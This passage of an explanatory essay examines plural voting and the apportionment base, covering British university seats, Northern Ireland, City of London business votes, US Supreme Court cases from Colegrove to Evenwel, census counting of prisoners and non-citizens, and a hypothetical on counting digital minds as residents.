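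Hansard partly supports Churchill. He read out a 1944 speech in which the Labour spokesman Frederick Pethick-Lawrence said that opponents of the plural vote had accepted it as part of a compromise. Prime Minister Clement Attlee replied that the agreement covered laws for that Parliament only. A Labour member of the conference said that the Conservatives had themselves broken the spirit of the deal by using university seats to bring back politicians whom ordinary voters had just rejected. Another Labour MP pointed out that Churchill had voted to abolish the university seats in 1912, when he was a Liberal minister.

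Churchill was probably right that Labour stood to gain. Labour held hardly any of the university seats, and twelve university members would almost certainly have wiped out its overall majority of five after the 1950 election. But the same Act redrew the constituencies, and Churchill expected Labour to lose seats as a result. The case against the second votes did not depend on Labour's motives, because Churchill accepted the principle of "one man, one vote" and asked only for exceptions to it. The Conservatives returned to power in 1951 and never restored the second votes.

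### How "one man, one vote" became a slogan

Reformers had asked for one vote per man since at least the 1770s, when Major John Cartwright campaigned for it. The phrase "one man, one vote" became common about a century later, helped by the pamphlets of the trade unionist George Howell, and the Liberals adopted it in their programme of 1891. By then most men could vote, so the slogan was mainly a complaint about men who voted more than once. This made it easy to explain, and people who opposed votes for women could easily support it.

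Conservatives answered with "one vote, one value", meaning that constituencies should be equal in size. They were thinking of Ireland, which had more seats than its population justified and mostly elected their opponents. In 1948 Churchill recalled seeing both slogans on placards in his youth. He told the Commons that the first principle, one vote per person, was almost entirely achieved, with barely a quarter of a million exceptions among 34 million votes, but that the second had made much less progress. Each side had supported the principle that suited it, and the modern rule combines the two.

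### Houses and votes in Northern Ireland

When Britain extended the local vote to all parliamentary electors in 1945, the Northern Ireland parliament at Stormont declined to follow. Local elections there remained open only to people who owned or rented a home, and to their husbands or wives. This excluded lodgers and adult children living with their parents, and roughly a quarter of parliamentary electors could not vote for their local council. Companies could appoint one voter for every £10 of their property's rateable value, up to six.

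The rule excluded poor Protestants as well as poor Catholics, but Catholics were more likely to be poor and to live in crowded homes. It also gave Unionist councils (those that supported the union with Britain, as most Protestants did) a reason not to house Catholics, because letting a house to a married couple created two voters. In June 1968 a council in County Tyrone gave a house in the village of Caledon to an unmarried 19-year-old Protestant woman while Catholic families were waiting. Austin Currie, a nationalist politician, occupied the house in protest.

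The Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association held its first march that August, and "one man, one vote" became its best-known demand. On 5 October police beat marchers in Londonderry in front of television cameras. The city had become a symbol of unfair elections, though its problem went beyond the franchise. The Cameron Commission, which investigated the disturbances, published these figures for the council election of 1967:

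| Ward | Catholic voters | Other voters | Councillors elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 10,047 | 1,138 | 8 non-Unionist |
| North | 2,530 | 3,946 | 8 Unionist |
| Waterside | 1,852 | 3,697 | 4 Unionist |
| Total | 14,429 | 8,781 | 8 non-Unionist, 12 Unionist |

Catholics were a clear majority of the voters even under the restricted franchise. They lost because the ward boundaries packed most of them into one ward. Giving everybody a vote would have added to their majority but might not have changed who ran the city.

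In November 1968 the Prime Minister of Northern Ireland, Terence O'Neill, promised to abolish the company vote, but he did not promise to let every adult vote in local elections. Stormont also abolished the extra votes for businesses and graduates in its own elections. The protests continued, and in April 1969 Unionist members of the Stormont parliament voted 28 to 22 to accept universal suffrage in local elections. O'Neill resigned within a week. By the time the reform became law that November, British troops were on the streets, and people were arguing instead about policing and whether Northern Ireland should exist.

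### Employers who choose voters in the City of London

The City of London lost its separate members of Parliament, but businesses still choose most of the voters for its council. The City has fewer than 10,000 residents and about 680,000 workers. Under the *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002*, an employer may appoint one voter if it has up to five workers, another for every five additional workers up to fifty, and another for every fifty beyond that.

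| Workers in one office | Voters appointed | Workers per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 500 | 19 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 109 | 46 |

Business voters make up about two-thirds of the City of London's electorate, according to Wright's *Limited competition in City of London elections this year*. Each votes as an individual, and charities, churches and hospitals can appoint voters too. The *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002* normally requires appointed voters to have worked mainly in the City for the previous year. They can also vote for the council where they live.

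The scale favours small firms, so a large firm could gain voters by splitting its workers among separate offices. According to BBC News' *The City*, each office appoints its own voters unless the offices are physically linked. A firm with 500 workers in one building has 19 voters, but in ten separate offices of fifty it would have 100. Renting ten offices in central London is expensive, however, and costs much more than forming another company in Delaware. In a ruling on a disputed registration, the City of London Corporation (2025) noted that a firm must be the owner or tenant of its premises, and that a simple licence to use shared workspace, which would be the cheapest option, is not enough.

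Milder forms of plural voting survive elsewhere in 2026. British Columbia lets people vote in local elections where they own property as well as where they live, though companies have no vote. New Zealand has a similar rule for local elections. Irish graduates elect six of the sixty members of the upper house, and in Hong Kong companies and other organisations help choose some members of the legislature.

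### Did extra votes improve decisions?

In all these places, the people who set the weights already had power and expected to keep it. Prussia's king decreed his voting classes after a revolution. In Belgium, a parliament elected by the richest few per cent of the population set the weights, and in Northern Ireland the governing party kept a local franchise that helped it. British plural votes began by accident, but from 1906 onwards the parties mostly attacked or defended them according to who was winning them. This doesn't prove that the weights were wrong, but it makes it hard to believe that anybody chose them by asking which voters had the best judgement.

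None of these governments seems to have tested whether its extra votes led to better laws. Prussia had an unusually good opportunity, because for over forty years the same men elected one parliament with equal votes and another with unequal ones. The two parliaments had different powers, so comparing them would have been difficult, but defenders of the three-class system do not appear to have tried. The evidence from Becker and Hornung shows that unequal votes changed how members voted, in a direction that suited the richest taxpayers, but not that those taxpayers were better judges of what the law should be.

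Britain's university seats have the best claim to have improved anything. Churchill said that their members could speak freely on awkward subjects such as divorce, and A. P. Herbert, an independent member for Oxford University, got a reform of the divorce law through Parliament in 1937. But Hansard also records Chuter Ede's list of distinguished members whom the universities had thrown out. Cambridge rejected Isaac Newton in 1705, and later Lord Palmerston for supporting the Reform Act. Oxford rejected Robert Peel for supporting Catholic emancipation, and then William Gladstone. According to Chuter Ede, most of the Oxford professors who voted had backed Peel and Gladstone, and graduates who lived elsewhere had outvoted Gladstone's supporters. If so, the most learned voters in the country lost to ordinary graduates, whose degrees entitled them to the same extra vote.

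## How did the US Supreme Court arrive at equal districts?

Parliaments ended plural voting in Belgium and Britain, but judges were mainly responsible for ending malapportionment in the United States. In 1946 the Supreme Court refused to deal with unequal districts, but by June 1964 it required states to draw districts of roughly equal population for both houses of their legislatures. The justices disagreed at every stage, and some of the losing arguments were good.

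### The political thicket

In 1946 Illinois still elected its members of Congress from districts that the state legislature had drawn in 1901. The largest had 914,053 people and the smallest 112,116. Three voters from crowded districts sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them four to three in *Colegrove v. Green* (1946).

Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for three of the four, thought the map wronged Illinois as a political community, not the three voters personally. A court could strike the map down but not draw another, so Illinois might have to elect all its members statewide, and the larger party could then take every seat. Besides, the Constitution lets Congress regulate congressional elections. Congress had required districts of roughly equal population in 1872 and again in 1911, then dropped the rule in 1929. Frankfurter wrote that "Courts ought not to enter this political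 thicket" and told voters to elect better state legislatures or turn to Congress.

The voters had complained that the state legislature's own districts were just as out of date, so the legislators who could redraw the map had an interest in keeping it. Reformers had met the same obstacle in the House of Commons before 1832. Hugo Black dissented, calling the Illinois districts "rotten boroughs", the old British term. He argued that if a state may not give some citizens half a vote by law, it may not do so by drawing districts. He didn't object to a statewide election, which would at least give everyone an equal say.

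Wiley Rutledge cast the deciding vote. He thought the Court had the power to hear the case but should not use it so close to an election. So although the voters lost, four of the seven justices who took part accepted that courts could hear such claims.

### *Baker v. Carr* lets the cases in

Tennessee had also kept a map from 1901. Voters who challenged it in the 1950s said that 37 per cent of the voting population elected 20 of the 33 state senators. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge. It dismissed or rejected four cases of this kind between 1947 and 1957.

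In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), another challenge to Tennessee's map, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to two that federal courts could hear the claim. Justice William Brennan pointed to the count of opinions in *Colegrove*. He also distinguished the claim from those based on the Constitution's guarantee that every state shall have a republican form of government, which courts had long refused to enforce because they had no workable standard for it. The Tennessee voters relied instead on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Brennan called the standards under that clause "well developed and familiar".

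Equal protection standards were familiar from cases about juries and schools, but nobody had worked out what they required of an electoral map. In Baker v. Carr (1962), the Court sent the case back to Tennessee without settling that question. Justice Frankfurter objected in dissent that judges would have to choose between rival theories of representation before they could call any map unequal. He was right about that, and the Court made its choice over the next two years. By the end of 1962, people in at least 34 states had challenged their legislative maps.

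### Georgia's county units

The phrase "one person, one vote" entered the Court's case law through *Gray v. Sanders* (1963), which concerned how Georgia's Democrats chose their candidates for statewide office, not how districts were drawn. Each county had a fixed number of units, and the candidate with the most votes in the county won them all. Under the version of this system that voters first challenged, Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, had six units for 556,326 people, while Echols County had two for 1,876, so one resident of Echols had the weight of 99 residents of Fulton.

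Justice William Douglas wrote that once a state has set the area an official will represent, everyone who votes there must have an equal vote. He said the idea of political equality from the Declaration of Independence to the Nineteenth Amendment "can mean only one thing—one person, one vote." This is doubtful as history, because the signers of the Declaration tolerated property tests for voting, and the amendments he listed dealt with particular matters such as race and sex. But his conclusion was hard to dispute for a single statewide contest, and only John Marshall Harlan dissented. Potter Stewart, who later objected to applying the rule to legislatures, agreed that voters within one constituency must have equal votes.

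*Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964) extended the rule to congressional districts, including the Atlanta district with three times the population of its neighbour. Black, who had dissented in *Colegrove*, wrote for the majority. He relied on the Constitution's statement that the people choose the House of Representatives, and on the bargain of 1787 that gave states House seats by population. He concluded that one person's vote must be worth as much as another's "as nearly as is practicable". Harlan answered that the delegates of 1787 had been arguing about how many members each state should have, and had left the districts to the states. Black's historical argument was weaker than Harlan's, and his reasoning did not apply to state legislatures because the clause he relied on covers only Congress.

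### Alabama after sixty years

Alabama's constitution required the legislature to reapportion itself after every census, but it had not done so since 1901. By 1960 the population had grown from 1.8 million to 3.2 million, almost entirely in the cities. Jefferson County, which includes Birmingham, had one state senator for 634,864 people, while Lowndes County had one for 15,417. In the lower house, Bullock County had two members for 13,462 people, and Mobile County had three for 314,301.

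Voters in Jefferson County sued in 1961. They had few other options. The state's highest court had refused to intervene, citizens could not put a proposal on the ballot themselves, and a constitutional amendment needed three-fifths of both houses before it could go to the voters. In July 1962, with a federal court about to hear the case, the legislature produced two plans that would take effect in 1966. One was a constitutional amendment giving each of the 67 counties a senator. The other, the Crawford-Webb Act, was a reserve in case the amendment failed. These figures come from the opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court in *Reynolds v. Sims*:

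| Plan | Population electing a Senate majority | Population electing a House majority | Largest ratio, Senate | Largest ratio, House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing districts | 25.1% | 25.7% | 41 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 67-Senator Amendment | 19.4% | about 43% | 59 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Crawford-Webb Act | 27.6% | about 37% | about 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The ratios compare the population per member in the most and least crowded districts. The legislature's amendment offered the cities a fairer House, but it would have given the 34 smallest counties a majority of the Senate, although their combined population was smaller than Jefferson County's. Senators elected by about 14 per cent of the population could also have blocked any later amendment.

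The federal court rejected both plans as permanent solutions. For the 1962 election it combined one plan's House with the other's Senate, hoping the new legislature would then reform itself.

### Warren's argument

On 15 June 1964 the Supreme Court agreed that all three plans were unconstitutional. Eight of the nine justices would have struck down Alabama's existing districts, but only six supported Chief Justice Earl Warren's reasoning, which applied well beyond Alabama.

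Warren began from the claim that the right to vote is "individual and personal", so the injured party was the voter in Birmingham, not Jefferson County or the state. This answered Frankfurter, who had treated unequal districts as a harm to the whole community that no individual could sue over.

He then likened unequal districts to a law giving some people several votes because of where they live. The comparison is sound as far as the weight of votes is concerned, since a voter in Birmingham had no more influence under an old map her legislature had neglected to redraw than she would have had under such a law. One could still object that the law insults the people with fewer votes, while the old map may only be the result of neglect.

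Warren asked what could justify the difference. "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres," he wrote, and voters elect them, not farms, cities or economic interests. In his view, equal protection means treating people alike if they stand in the same relation to a government action. All citizens of a state live under its legislature's laws, so a farmer and a city dweller stand in the same relation to the legislature. Any reason for weighting their votes differently would have to bear on the purpose of apportionment, which he took to be fair and effective representation for everyone.

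In Reynolds v. Sims (1964), Chief Justice Earl Warren also argued that a majority of a state's people should be able to elect a majority of its legislators. He reasoned that letting a minority control the legislature would wrong the majority more than majority rule could wrong the minority, whom the Constitution protected in other ways. For the same reason, he required equal districts in both houses. If only one house followed population, a minority could control the other and block whatever the first passed.

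Much of this depends on treating representation as something individuals have in equal shares. Robert Inglis, defending the old House of Commons in 1831, thought Parliament should represent interests, and he would have seen nothing odd in separate representation for agriculture. Warren ruled out that theory, without refuting it, by stating that voters, not interests, elect legislators.

### What about the US Senate?

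Alabama's amendment gave each county one senator, much as the Constitution gives each state two. In the 1960 census, New York had about 74 times as many people as Alaska, so the US Senate was more unequal than any of the plans the Court was striking down.

Warren replied that states and counties had different origins. The original states had been independent governments, and the small ones would not have joined the union without equal representation in the Senate. Counties had never been sovereign. A state creates them to help with its administration and can change or abolish them. He noted that the original constitutions of 36 states had based representation in both houses wholly or mainly on population. The Northwest Ordinance, the 1787 law for governing western territory, had also required representation by population, which suggested that the founders did not mean the Senate as a model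 for state legislatures.

Warren conceded that nearly three-quarters of the states had never been independent, so the bargain among sovereign governments did not explain how Wyoming or Nebraska got their senators. His better argument was that the Constitution itself sets the composition of the US Senate, so a court cannot hold it unconstitutional, whereas Alabama's Senate had to comply with the Fourteenth Amendment. That explains why judges must leave the US Senate alone, but it does not show that the Senate's inequality is fair. If a vote's weight should never depend on where the voter lives, the US Senate is a large exception that survives because of a political bargain.

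### How equal is equal enough?

Warren asked states for "an honest and good faith effort" to make districts equal in population, but declined to set a numerical limit on deviations. States could depart somewhat from equality for a rational purpose, such as following county boundaries, but not merely because of history, economic interests or the size of an area. He thought modern transport had removed most of the case for overrepresenting remote places. Redrawing the map every ten years would be enough, but doing it less often would be suspect.

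In later cases, the Court has generally tolerated a population gap of up to 10 per cent between the largest and smallest state legislative districts. It is much stricter about congressional districts. In 1983 it struck down a New Jersey congressional map with a gap of less than 1 per cent because the state had not justified the gap.

Warren's remark about county boundaries anticipated partisan gerrymandering. If map-makers can ignore every existing boundary, they can draw districts that favour their own party even when the populations are equal. The U.S. Supreme Court has since held that partisan gerrymandering is a political question, because judges have no manageable standard for it.

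Racial vote dilution is also separate from unequal population. Suppose a city has ten districts with equal populations and a third of its voters are Black. If white voters always vote together, a map that spreads Black voters evenly can leave them unable to elect anyone. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, challengers had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members tended to vote alike, and that the majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat their candidates. In the Fenwick Island case, Karsnitz wrote that such claims are probably no longer viable after *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026). The rule that districts must have equal populations comes from the earlier cases and does not depend on race.

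### Harlan's dissent

Harlan dissented alone in *Reynolds*. He wrote that Warren's argument, without its "aphorisms", came down to the claim that "equal" means "equal", and that it ignored the rest of the Fourteenth Amendment.

Under the Fourteenth Amendment's second section, a state that denies adult men the vote, or "in any way" abridges it, must lose seats in Congress in proportion. The section expressly covers elections for state legislatures. Justice Harlan inferred that the framers had accepted that states could restrict voting, and had set a penalty for doing so. Senator Jacob Howard, presenting the measure in 1866, had told the Senate that the first section, which contains the equal protection clause, did not give anyone the right to vote. He said that three-quarters of the states would never ratify an amendment that did.

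The states' constitutions also supported Harlan. Of the 23 loyal states that ratified the Amendment before 1870, five apportioned at least one house without regard to population, and ten more favoured thinly settled areas. Congress also examined the constitutions of the defeated southern states before readmitting them. Florida's gave each county at least one representative and at most four, so Dade County had one for 85 people. When a member of Congress objected to this, a colleague answered that the committees had found the document "republican and proper". If equal protection required equal districts, Congress approved a Florida constitution that violated the Amendment it was making Florida ratify.

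Harlan also argued that if the Fourteenth Amendment already guaranteed an equal vote, the country would not have needed the Fifteenth and Nineteenth Amendments to give Black men, and later women, the vote.

Warren answered none of this, and Harlan had much the better case about what people expected in 1868. But his reading has awkward results. If the equal protection clause has nothing to do with voting, it would not stop a state from giving left-handed people three votes each. The Court had also used the clause in 1927 to strike down a Texas law that barred Black voters from Democratic primaries. Harlan attributed that decision to the justices' doubts about whether primaries counted as elections. Anyone who thinks the clause must forbid some ways of weighting votes needs a test for which ones, and there isn't one in what people expected in 1868.

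Harlan also objected to judges doing this work. A federal court had given Delaware's legislature thirteen days to act on its districts and hinted that its laws might otherwise be invalid. Harlan thought such intervention damaged the states, and that citizens who relied on courts for political reform might become complacent. He listed ten factors that the Court would no longer let states consider in drawing districts, including geography, occupation and citizens' access to their representatives. "People are not ciphers," he wrote, and a legislator can represent them only by speaking for their interests, many of which depend on where they live.

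That last point is true, but it doesn't show that rural interests deserve more votes per person than urban ones. As for the courts, Alabama's voters had waited sixty years, and every political remedy needed the consent of legislators who benefited from the delay. Harlan also predicted that judges would find no usable standard, but equal population proved one of the easier constitutional rules to apply, because a court needs only the census and division. He was right that the rule would leave the shape of districts undecided.

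### When the voters choose an unequal map

The argument that voters' remedies were blocked did not apply in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. Colorado General Assembly* (1964), decided on the same day as *Reynolds*, because Coloradans could put a constitutional amendment on the ballot themselves. They needed signatures equal to 8 per cent of the votes in the last election for secretary of state. In November 1962 they voted on two amendments. Amendment No. 7 based the lower house on population but kept extra Senate seats for rural areas. Amendment No. 8 would have based both houses on population.

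No. 7 passed by 305,700 votes to 172,725, and No. 8 failed by 311,749 to 149,822. A majority in every county preferred No. 7, including the counties around Denver whose residents it disadvantaged. Under No. 7, a third of the population could elect a majority of the Senate, and the largest population ratio between districts was 3.6 to 1. The lower federal court said the idea that the voters had discriminated against themselves "appalls rather than convinces," and upheld the plan by two votes to one.

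Stewart would also have upheld Colorado's plan. In a dissent that Tom Clark joined, he argued that a plan had to be rational in light of the state's needs and must not let a minority systematically frustrate the will of the majority. He had voted against Alabama's existing map because nobody could give a reason for it. Colorado had reasons for its plan, since mountains divide the state and its thinly settled regions had their own concerns about matters such as water. A majority could also change the plan whenever it liked. Stewart thought that representation means accommodating different groups, and that the Court had replaced this with "sixth-grade arithmetic". Clark would have let a state apportion one house on a basis other than population as long as it apportioned the other by population.

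Warren first questioned whether voters had meant to choose inequality. Amendment No. 8 would have kept countywide elections for senators, in which each Denver voter had to choose eight at once, so some people may have rejected it because of the long ballot. This may explain part of the result, but it is a weak reason to discount majorities of nearly two to one. Warren's main argument was that a majority cannot vote away an individual's right to an equal vote.

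The Colorado case is the hardest. Stewart's tests would have let the Court strike down Alabama's apportionment without forcing one theory of representation on every state. But Denver residents who voted for Amendment No. 7 were entitled to give up only their own equal weight, and they also reduced the weight of neighbours who had voted against it and of people who had not yet moved there. No. 7 fixed the number of senators for each county, while the underrepresented areas were growing fast and many of the favoured ones were shrinking. A state that relied on its voters' consent would have had to ask for it again as the population changed.

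### Votes by the acre

Nine years after Warren wrote that legislators do not represent acres, the Court allowed a public water district in California to give landowners votes in proportion to the value of their land. The district in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973) stored and distributed water for about 193,000 acres of farmland. Only 77 people lived there, most of them employees of the farming companies. Landowners, including corporations, had one vote for every $100 of assessed land value, and residents without land had no vote.

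Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six justices, gave two reasons for exempting the district from one person, one vote. The district had a narrow purpose, providing no schools, roads or police, and its costs fell on landowners in proportion to the benefit their land received. This reasoning resembles Ireton's stake argument at Putney, but it is more convincing when applied to a body that does little except charge landowners for water.

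Douglas, dissenting, described a flood in 1969 during which the board voted six to four to put off diverting water into a neighbouring lake bed, where the company with the most votes leased land for crops. One of the plaintiffs had a house about fifteen feet below the crest of the flood, but he had no vote because he owned no farmland in the district. He had a stake in what the board did, even though he paid none of its charges.

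*Ball v. James* (1981) extended the exception. An Arizona water district let landowners vote according to their acreage. It also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people, many of them in Phoenix, and used the income to subsidise its water. The Court upheld the system by five votes to four. Stewart, writing for the majority, reasoned that water was still the district's main purpose and that people who bought its electricity were only customers. The four dissenters thought that a public body of that size was exercising governmental power over those customers.

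The exception has not spread to ordinary local government. In 1974, as Karsnitz recounts, the Delaware Supreme Court held that Dover had burdened the right to vote by weighting votes on annexation according to the value of each voter's property. When votes are strictly proportional to land, a landowner gains nothing by splitting a holding among friends, but only because the landowner already has the extra votes. The same would have been true of East India stock.

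### Equal numbers of whom?

In all these cases the Court assumed it was already settled which persons there were to count. In *Gray*, Douglas wrote of equality "among those who meet the basic qualifications", which left the state to decide who met them. Warren mentioned districts with equal numbers of "residents, or citizens, or voters" without choosing between them, although the choice matters where many residents cannot vote. Whichever he meant, a census or a register would supply the number, and he took that number as given.

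The equal-population rule gives seats to places where the population has grown, regardless of why it grew. That is reasonable if a county can gain people only through births and migration, and nobody had a reason to question it in 1964. Warren knew that populations could change "with amazing rapidity", but he was thinking of people moving from farms to cities, and redrawing the districts every ten years could keep up with that.

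Digital minds would remove that limit if the law counted them as people. Alabama had 3,244,286 inhabitants in 1960 and 35 state senators. If somebody in one county had made 95,420 copies of a digital mind and the census had included them, the copies would have filled a whole Senate district when the map was next redrawn. The other 34 districts would have had 95,420 human inhabitants each, and the map would have passed Warren's test.

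## Who counts toward representation when some residents cannot vote?

The imagined copies in Alabama would have filled a Senate district whether or not they could vote. Officials allocate seats by population, and the population they count, called the apportionment base, usually includes people who cannot vote, such as children. A place with a larger base gets more seats, but only its voters choose who fills them.

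### Three-fifths of a person

The US Constitution of 1787 gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of its enslaved population. Southern delegates wanted to count enslaved people in full, and some northern delegates wanted to leave them out. Enslaved people had no vote in the southern states, so a higher fraction would only have given more power to the people who held them.

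After the census of 1790, Congress gave each state one seat for every 33,000 people in its base and ignored remainders. Virginia had 454,983 free inhabitants and 292,627 enslaved ones, so its base was

454,983 + 3/5 × 292,627 ≈ 630,559

Counting three-fifths of its enslaved residents gave Virginia 19 House seats, whereas its free population alone would have given it 13. The same calculation for Virginia, Maryland, the Carolinas, Georgia and Kentucky together gives 47 seats instead of 33.

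The estimate of 14 extra seats assumes that Congress would have let the House shrink. If Congress had kept the House at 105 members, northern states would have gained some of the seats that the South lost. According to *A Compact for the Good of America?*, an essay from the African American Intellectual History Society, the North would have had a 19.0 per cent lead in the House on free population alone. The clause cut this lead to 8.6 per cent, a shift of five or six seats from North to South in a House of 105.

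AAIHS also reports that the clause changed the result of over 55 per cent of roll-call votes in the Congress of 1799–1801, which could be true only if most of those votes were close. The clause also affected presidential elections, because each state's votes for president depended on its seats in Congress. Garry Wills wrote in The New York Review of Books that the clause helped Thomas Jefferson win in 1800. Historians disagree about whether Jefferson would have lost without it.

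The Constitution also applied the three-fifths ratio to direct taxes, so slave states were supposed to pay more tax in return for their extra seats, but Congress seldom levied direct taxes. Jensen, in *Three-fifths Clause*, writes that the slave states hated the tax condition and that few people foresaw how much power the clause would bring them.

A more sceptical account, Marquette University Law School's *What Difference Did the Constitution’s Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?* (2013), points out that in 1850 the South had about 39 per cent of the country's population, free and enslaved, and 38 per cent of the House, so by that measure it was not over-represented. But about a third of those southerners were enslaved, and the House members whose seats they helped to create voted to keep them in slavery.

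### A penalty that Congress never used

Abolition threatened to reward the defeated South. Once the law counted nearly four million formerly enslaved people in full, the former slave states stood to gain roughly a dozen seats, while most of them still let no Black man vote. Congress's answer was section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment (1868), the penalty that Harlan cited in his *Reynolds* dissent. It counted "the whole number of persons in each State", apart from Native Americans who were not taxed, but cut an offending state's base in proportion:

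reduced base = *P* × (1 − *d*/*m*)

Here *P* is the state's population, *m* is its number of male citizens aged 21 or over, and *d* is how many of them the state kept from voting for any reason except rebellion or crime. A state could shut Black men out, but if it had a million people and excluded 80,000 of its 200,000 adult male citizens, it would lose 40 per cent of its base for representation and count as having 600,000 people.

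Congress never enforced this penalty. Census takers tried to count the excluded men in 1870, but they found so few that officials distrusted the figures, and Congress made no reductions. The Fifteenth Amendment had by then banned racial exclusion, which made a penalty for it seem less necessary. From 1890 onwards, southern states removed Black men from the registers with literacy tests and poll taxes that did not mention race. To apply the penalty, officials would have had to work out how many men these laws had excluded and how many had simply not registered. A few northern Republicans proposed cutting southern seats anyway, but southern members resisted, most northern members did not want to fight over it, and courts left the matter to Congress. White southern voters therefore gained seats because the whole Black population was counted, whereas before the war only three-fifths of enslaved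 people had been.

### Soldiers in Hawaii

Differences in the proportion of residents who are voters also affect representation within states. In 1960 the island of Oahu had 79 per cent of Hawaii's population but 73 per cent of its registered voters, probably because many of its residents were soldiers and sailors who had not registered. Hawaii apportioned seats in its lower house by registered voters. On that basis, two of Oahu's districts were entitled to six members rather than the 11 they would have had by total population, and two others were entitled to ten rather than eight.

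In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burns v. Richardson* (1966), Justice William Brennan wrote that no decision had required states to count foreigners, temporary residents or people who had lost the vote for a crime. He left such choices to the states unless the Constitution forbade them. He was warier of counting only registered voters, because politicians who kept a group off the register could then deny its neighbourhoods seats as well. The Court accepted Hawaii's use of registered voters for the time being because the results were close to those from counting the state's citizens.

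Brennan also considered the effect of counting everybody. At one point in the Second World War, military personnel on Oahu had made up about half of the territory's population. If Hawaii had counted them all, permanent residents of the districts with bases might have had much more voting power than people elsewhere. The Navy would have increased those districts' populations by posting people there, and could have reduced them again by moving people out.

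### Equal residents or equal voters?

Two Texas voters later asked the Court to require districts with equal numbers of eligible voters. The gap between the largest and smallest Texas Senate districts was 8.04 per cent when measured by total population, within the usual limit of 10 per cent, but over 40 per cent when measured by eligible voters. Both plaintiffs lived in districts with unusually many voters.

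The challengers to Texas's map asked for voter equality, under which each eligible voter has the same weight. The map followed representational equality, under which each legislator represents the same number of residents. A map can satisfy both only if every district has the same proportion of eligible voters.

In *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Texas. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six of them, relied partly on history. The founders had based House seats on the number of inhabitants, and in the 1860s Congress considered basing them on the number of voters but decided against it. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but objected that those debates were about how much power each state should have, not how a state should draw its own districts. He had a point. The founders' formula is also an awkward precedent for representing everyone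 equally, since it gave slaveholders extra seats for the people they enslaved.

Ginsburg's practical argument was better. People who cannot vote still have a stake in policy, and they ask their representative's office for help. If every member has the same number of residents, each resident has a similar chance of being heard. This is a good reason to let states use total population, but it does not show that counting only voters would be unjust. Muller notes in *Evenwel v. Abbott* that the Court left open whether a state may do that. A win for the plaintiffs could also have shifted power to rural districts, which would generally have helped Republicans, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rejects challenge to use of total population*.

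### Prisoners counted where they are held

The US Census Bureau counts prisoners where they are held, although nearly every state bars them from voting while they are in prison. Anamosa, Iowa, once had a council ward of about 1,400 people, fewer than 60 of whom lived outside the state prison. Each resident outside the prison had more than twenty times the voting weight of a resident in the town's other wards, and in 2005 a man won the seat with two write-in votes.

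Representational equality does not justify counting prisoners where they are held. Anyone who thinks prisoners deserve representation can still object that the Census Bureau assigns them to the wrong representative. Prisoners do not use the prison town's roads or schools, and many soon leave. Kajstura (2026), writing for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against the practice, reports that 42 per cent of people released from state prisons in 2018 had served less than a year, and that nearly three-quarters of prisoners move between facilities before they go home. Nearly half of Americans now live in places that correct the census figures before drawing districts, usually by counting prisoners at their home addresses. The Bureau still proposes to count prisoners "at the facility" in 2030.

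### Non-citizens and the 2030 census

The same proposal would leave out all non-citizens without permanent residence (a green card) when House seats are next divided among the states. Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that about 16 million immigrants lacked permanent status. In 2020, the Pew Research Center estimated that leaving out only undocumented immigrants might give California, Florida and Texas one fewer seat each. A later study found that doing so would have made little difference to which party controlled the House since 1980. Neither analysis covers the legal temporary residents whom the proposal would also exclude.

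The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) bases the government's case on "usual residence", which officials have used since 1790 to decide who lives where. In 1992 the Supreme Court let the Bureau count federal employees posted overseas towards their home states, reasoning that residence could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". The Bureau argues that people without permanent status lack a sufficient tie and allegiance to the United States. The ACLU (2026) answers that the Constitution requires a count of the "whole number of persons", and that every census since 1790 has counted people where they live regardless of citizenship.

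The opponents have the stronger argument. Letting the Bureau add absent people who have ties to a state does not show that it may subtract people who live there, and somebody who has lived in Houston for twenty years has an enduring tie to it, whatever their immigration status. Section 2 also uses "persons" for those to be counted and "male citizens" for those whose exclusion would cost a state seats, so the difference in wording was evidently intended.

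The public submitted 149,928 comments by the deadline of 2 November 2026, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). Most opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in early December. In *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, Marcum (2026) expects the government to adopt it almost unchanged. He thinks a lawsuit or a spending bill could stop it, but he considers a reversal by the next administration more likely.

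### Four hundred thousand minds in a data centre

Suppose that a future law counts digital minds as residents but gives them no vote, and that two districts each elect one member.

| District | Human voters | Digital minds | Population counted | Relative weight of a human vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 1 |
| B | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 5 |

The populations are exactly equal, so this map would pass the test that Texas's map passed. But a vote in B counts five times as much as one in A. The gap in voters is about 133 per cent by the measure used in *Evenwel*, which adds the largest percentage deviations above and below the average.

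Counting each mind as a fraction *f* of a person would shrink the advantage without removing it. If the law allocates seats in proportion to this count, a vote in B has 1 + 4*f* times the weight of a vote in A, or 3.4 times if *f* is three-fifths. As with enslaved people in 1787, counting the minds more fully would give more say to their voting neighbours but not to the minds themselves.

Slaveholders were voters, so they used the extra power themselves. A company that owned the 400,000 minds would have to win over B's human voters, but there would be few of them. If everyone voted in a two-candidate race, 50,001 votes would win the seat in B, compared with 250,001 in A. The company could choose a thinly populated district where it would be the main employer and taxpayer. Local politicians would want to attract more minds, because more minds would bring more seats, and would have little reason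 to let the minds vote.

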